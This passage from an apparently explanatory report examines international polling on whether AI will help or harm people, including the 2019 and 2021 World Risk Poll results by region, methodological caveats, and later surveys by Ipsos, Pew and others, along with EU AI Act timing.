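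The EU has partly done this for its own market. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements. The commission's paper on EU standards had explained that a system that follows the official harmonised standards counts as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that consultations on the Act found that harmonised standards for high-risk systems were still not available and that there were delays in naming the organisations that would carry out assessments.

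The EU responded by postponing the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Until the first date, a public agency in the EU can buy a stand-alone system for a high-risk use without the assessment that the Act will require.

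## The same question in 2021 and international polls up to 2026

Gallup asked the help-or-harm question again for the second World Risk Poll, while the commission was preparing its final report. It interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories, most of them between June and December 2021. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), 39% of people expected AI to mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, and 28% expected it to mostly harm them. In the countries that took part both times, the 2019 figures were 40% and 30%. The worldwide net score (help minus harm) barely changed, from +10 to +11.

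Between 2019 and 2021, the figures rose sharply in some regions and fell sharply in others. The table shows the eight regions whose figures cover the same part of the world in both years, although a few countries took part only once. The 2019 figures come from Neudert and colleagues, except those for Southern Europe, which the Foundation published.

| Region | Help 2019 (%) | Harm 2019 (%) | Net 2019 | Help 2021 (%) | Harm 2021 (%) | Net 2021 |
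| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26 | 49 | −23 | 30 | 34 | −4 |
| Southern Europe | 37 | 51 | −14 | 44 | 35 | +9 |
| North America | 41 | 47 | −6 | 33 | 34 | −1 |
| South Asia | 31 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 36 | −5 |
| Central Asia | 36 | 34 | +2 | 33 | 28 | +5 |
| Middle East | 38 | 33 | +5 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Southeast Asia | 37 | 25 | +12 | 33 | 27 | +6 |
| East Asia | 59 | 11 | +48 | 57 | 13 | +44 |

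East Asia was still by far the most hopeful region. China, which had stood out in the 2020 report, now had a net score of +43, behind South Korea at +55 and Japan at +49.

In 2021 every part of Europe leaned towards expecting AI to help rather than harm, whereas Europe as a whole had a net score of −5 in 2019. In Northern and Western Europe 48% expected help and 27% expected harm. In Eastern Europe the figures were 38% and 27%, and Southern Europe had a net score of +9. Seven of the ten countries with the highest net scores were in Northern and Western Europe, led by Finland at +48 and Sweden at +44. The East–West divide that Neudert and colleagues had described no longer fitted Europe.

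Africa, by contrast, became more pessimistic. Its net score was +10 in 2019, but in 2021 all four African regions had negative scores, from −7 in Central and Western Africa to −29 in Eastern Africa. Eastern Africa was the only region where a majority expected harm, with 51% expecting harm and 22% expecting help. The share expecting harm was 62% in Tanzania and 57% in both Kenya and Uganda.

### Why the shifts may not be changes of mind

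Shifts of 20 points or more are too large to be sampling error. But the pollsters interview different people each time, so the results can't show that anyone changed their mind. Several features of the survey also changed between rounds.

The wording of the question also changed. In 2019 AI was the last item on a list, after genetically modified food and nuclear power. In 2021 it had its own question, about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". The words "on their own" were new. They suggest a machine without human supervision, which could make people more wary, especially those who know little about AI and have only the description to go by. In Eastern Africa only 29% of people had used the internet in the previous month.

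The surrounding questions were different too. The 2019 survey also asked about genetically modified food, which was so unpopular that AI may have seemed better by comparison. In 2021, interviewers asked about AI just after asking whether people would feel safe in a car without a human driver, and 65% said they would not. Before that, internet users had answered questions about the theft and misuse of their personal data. These differences could have pushed the 2021 answers towards harm. But everyone heard the new wording and the question about cars, so these changes can't by themselves explain why Southern Europe became more hopeful while Africa became less so.

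In North America, opinion among people who took a side hardly changed between 2019 and 2021, with 53% of them expecting harm in 2019 and 51% in 2021. The share of all respondents expecting harm fell from 47% to 34%, and the share expecting help fell from 41% to 33%, because the share who took neither side rose from 12% to about a third.

One possible reason is when interviewers told people they could say "no opinion". In 2019 they said so before reading the list of technologies, so two other items came between this invitation and AI. In 2021 they said so directly after the question on AI. However, the shifts elsewhere remain after the same calculation. Among people who took a side, the share expecting harm fell from 65% to 53% in Latin America and from 58% to 44% in Southern Europe.

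Twenty-three countries and territories also dropped out after 2019, thirteen of them African. Eastern Africa went from eleven countries to seven and lost Ethiopia, its most populous, so the two regional averages cover quite different populations. This is less of a problem in the rest of Africa, where Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa took part both times.

The interview method also changed in 36 of the 119 countries and territories that were in both waves. Gallup interviewed people there in person in 2019 but by telephone in 2021, because of the pandemic (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2022). The Foundation warns that telephone surveys can miss part of the population where phones are common but not universal. Gallup adjusted its sampling and weighting to compensate, but the change may still have affected the answers.

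This matters most for Latin America, where Gallup telephoned people in eight of the 18 countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and Argentina, which largely determine the regional average. Gallup normally interviews in person there, and by 2025 it was doing so again in all 18 countries it covered. People who are easy to reach by phone are probably also more likely to be online, and people with internet access were more hopeful about AI. The switch to telephones could therefore explain some of the 19-point rise in the region's net score.

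Interview method is not a general explanation. Gallup also used telephones in six of the nine countries in Southeast Asia, where the net score fell. In Eastern Africa it interviewed in person everywhere except Mauritius. It used telephones in both waves in North America, and usually does so in Italy and Spain, which have most of the weight in the Southern European score.

The pandemic may have changed opinions as well as methods, since many people had to work, study and shop online. In the 119 countries and territories in both waves, the share of people who had used the internet in the past month rose from 54% to 63%. In low-income countries it rose only from 20% to 22%. These figures are consistent with people becoming more comfortable with technology where they used it more, but the pollsters didn't ask people to explain their answers.

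East Asia's optimism is the most secure of the 2019 findings because it persisted when the question changed and, in China, when the interviewing method changed too. North America's near-even split also held among people who expressed a view. The swings in Latin America and Africa are much harder to interpret. A Brazilian agency that had read the 2020 report as a forecast of strong public resistance would have had good reason to doubt that forecast two years later.

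### Internet access, religion and discrimination

The Foundation also compared groups of people within the 2021 results:

| Group | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has internet access | 44 | 26 |
| No internet access | 28 | 32 |
| Religion important in daily life | 32 | 34 |
| Religion not important in daily life | 48 | 21 |
| Has experienced discrimination | 35 | 35 |
| Has not experienced discrimination | 33 | 32 |

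Education doesn't explain all of the gap in the first two rows. Among people with eight years of schooling or less, 34% expected AI to help, compared with 43% of those in the group who had internet access. *A Digital World*, Lloyd's Register Foundation's short summary of the results, suggests that familiarity may build confidence, since views were more positive in countries that lead in developing AI.

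The United States does not fit that idea well. It is one of the leaders, and 93% of North Americans had recently used the internet, yet only 32% of Americans expected AI to help and 34% expected harm. People with internet access also tend to have more money, live in cities and have a better chance of gaining from new technology, any of which could make them more hopeful. Giving more people internet access would therefore not necessarily change what they think of AI.

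The Foundation thought religion might explain part of the American result. Among Americans who said religion was important in their daily lives, 25% expected AI to help, compared with 43% of other Americans. Religious people were also less hopeful worldwide, even among those with both internet access and a post-secondary education, where 47% of religious people expected AI to help, compared with 64% of others. The Foundation inferred that AI makes many people uneasy for theological reasons, but interviewers did not ask about theology. Part of the global gap probably reflects where people live, because East Asia is the most hopeful region and few people there say religion is important to them.

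Worldwide, people who had experienced discrimination based on race, nationality, skin colour or sex were more likely to have a view than those who had not, but the balance of opinion differed little between the two groups. These figures leave out China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where Gallup could not ask about discrimination, so they are not comparable with the world total.

In 16 countries the difference was much larger, with people who had faced discrimination at least 10 percentage points more likely to expect harm. These countries included Norway, Denmark and Sweden, although all three were very optimistic overall. In each, 21% to 26% of people who had faced discrimination expected harm, compared with 11% to 15% of everyone else.

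The Foundation suggests that these people may feel threatened as they learn that AI can discriminate. That is plausible, and Neudert and Howard had the same danger in mind when they made inclusive design their first principle. But a sample of 1,000 may contain only 100 or 200 people who report discrimination, and a search through more than a hundred countries would find a few large gaps by chance. The three Scandinavian results are more convincing together than any one would be alone.

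The question about self-driving cars may be the most useful comparison for public agencies, because it concerned a particular use of AI. Worldwide, 39% expected AI to mostly help people, but only 27% would feel safe in a self-driving car, and the share was no higher than 45% in any country. In Sweden, 58% expected AI to mostly help, while 40% would feel safe in such a car. The poll had no question about AI in public services. In the nearest question, which was about data, 68% of internet users said they were very or somewhat worried that their government would use their personal information without permission.

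### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The World Risk Poll ran again in 2023 and 2025, but it seems to have dropped the help-or-harm question. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), which covers the 143,459 interviews from 2025, mentions AI only as a subject of earlier waves. The Foundation's stated priorities for new questions were climate change, extreme weather and disaster warnings.

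Even if Gallup asked the question again, the results would be difficult to compare with those from 2019. Since 2023, Gallup has surveyed China through online panels that people choose to join, instead of a random sample. China has so much weight in the East Asian and global averages that a change of method there could look like a change in world opinion.

The newer international surveys measure different things. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth in an annual Ipsos series, covers 32 countries. The polling company measures excitement and nervousness separately, and found that the two were almost equally common worldwide and that often the same people felt both. Someone who hopes AI will improve medicine but fears for their job can report both feelings to Ipsos. In the World Risk Poll, that person would have had to choose "mostly help" or "mostly harm", or decline to take a side.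 A net score near zero may therefore mean that many people in a country have mixed feelings, or that the country is split into two camps.

Ipsos also found that attitudes had changed little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT arrived. Both World Risk Polls that included the AI question came before that shift. Many people asked about "machines or robots" in 2019 had probably never knowingly used AI, while someone answering in 2026 is likely to think of a chatbot.

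Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) is based on a survey in 25 countries in spring 2025. Pew, an American research organisation, asked how much people had heard about AI, whether its use made them concerned or excited, and whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate it. The question about trust is closer to the commission's subject than the help-or-harm question was, but it covers trust in governments to regulate AI rather than to use it.

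The University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a global study with the accounting firm KPMG, examines what leads people to trust and accept AI systems and tracks the main measures over time in 17 countries. It also looks separately at employees and students, which is useful because people may trust a tool they use at work more than one that an agency uses to judge them.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI research institute HAI, brings together these three surveys and several others. It reports that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans expect less from AI and are more sceptical. In the Ipsos survey, too, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America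 more nervous.

Two findings from the 2020 report recur in some form. North Americans were uneasy in 2019, almost evenly split in 2021 and among the more nervous in 2026. Asian optimism has also lasted, although East Asia was the most optimistic region by far in the World Risk Poll, while Stanford HAI singles out Southeast Asia. European opinion is less consistent. It leaned towards expecting harm from AI in 2019, towards expecting help in 2021 and towards nervousness in 2026. The last two results don't necessarily conflict, because a European can expect AI to be useful and still be nervous about it.

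Latin America had the lowest net score of any region in 2019, but Ipsos now places it among the more excited regions. Part of this difference may arise because Ipsos surveys people online, and online panels in poorer countries include too many people who are well connected and live in cities.

The 2021 poll allows a rough estimate of the effect of leaving out people who are offline. Worldwide, the share expecting AI to help was 16 points higher among people with internet access than among those without. If the gap were similar in each region, leaving out people who had not been online in the past month would raise the figure by about 3 points in Latin America, where they made up about 20%, and by about 11 points in South Asia, where they made up 69%. The true effect could be larger, because people who join survey panels are not typical even of internet users. Still, the missing offline population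 is unlikely to explain most of Latin America's shift, some of which had already appeared in the 2021 poll, which included people without internet access.
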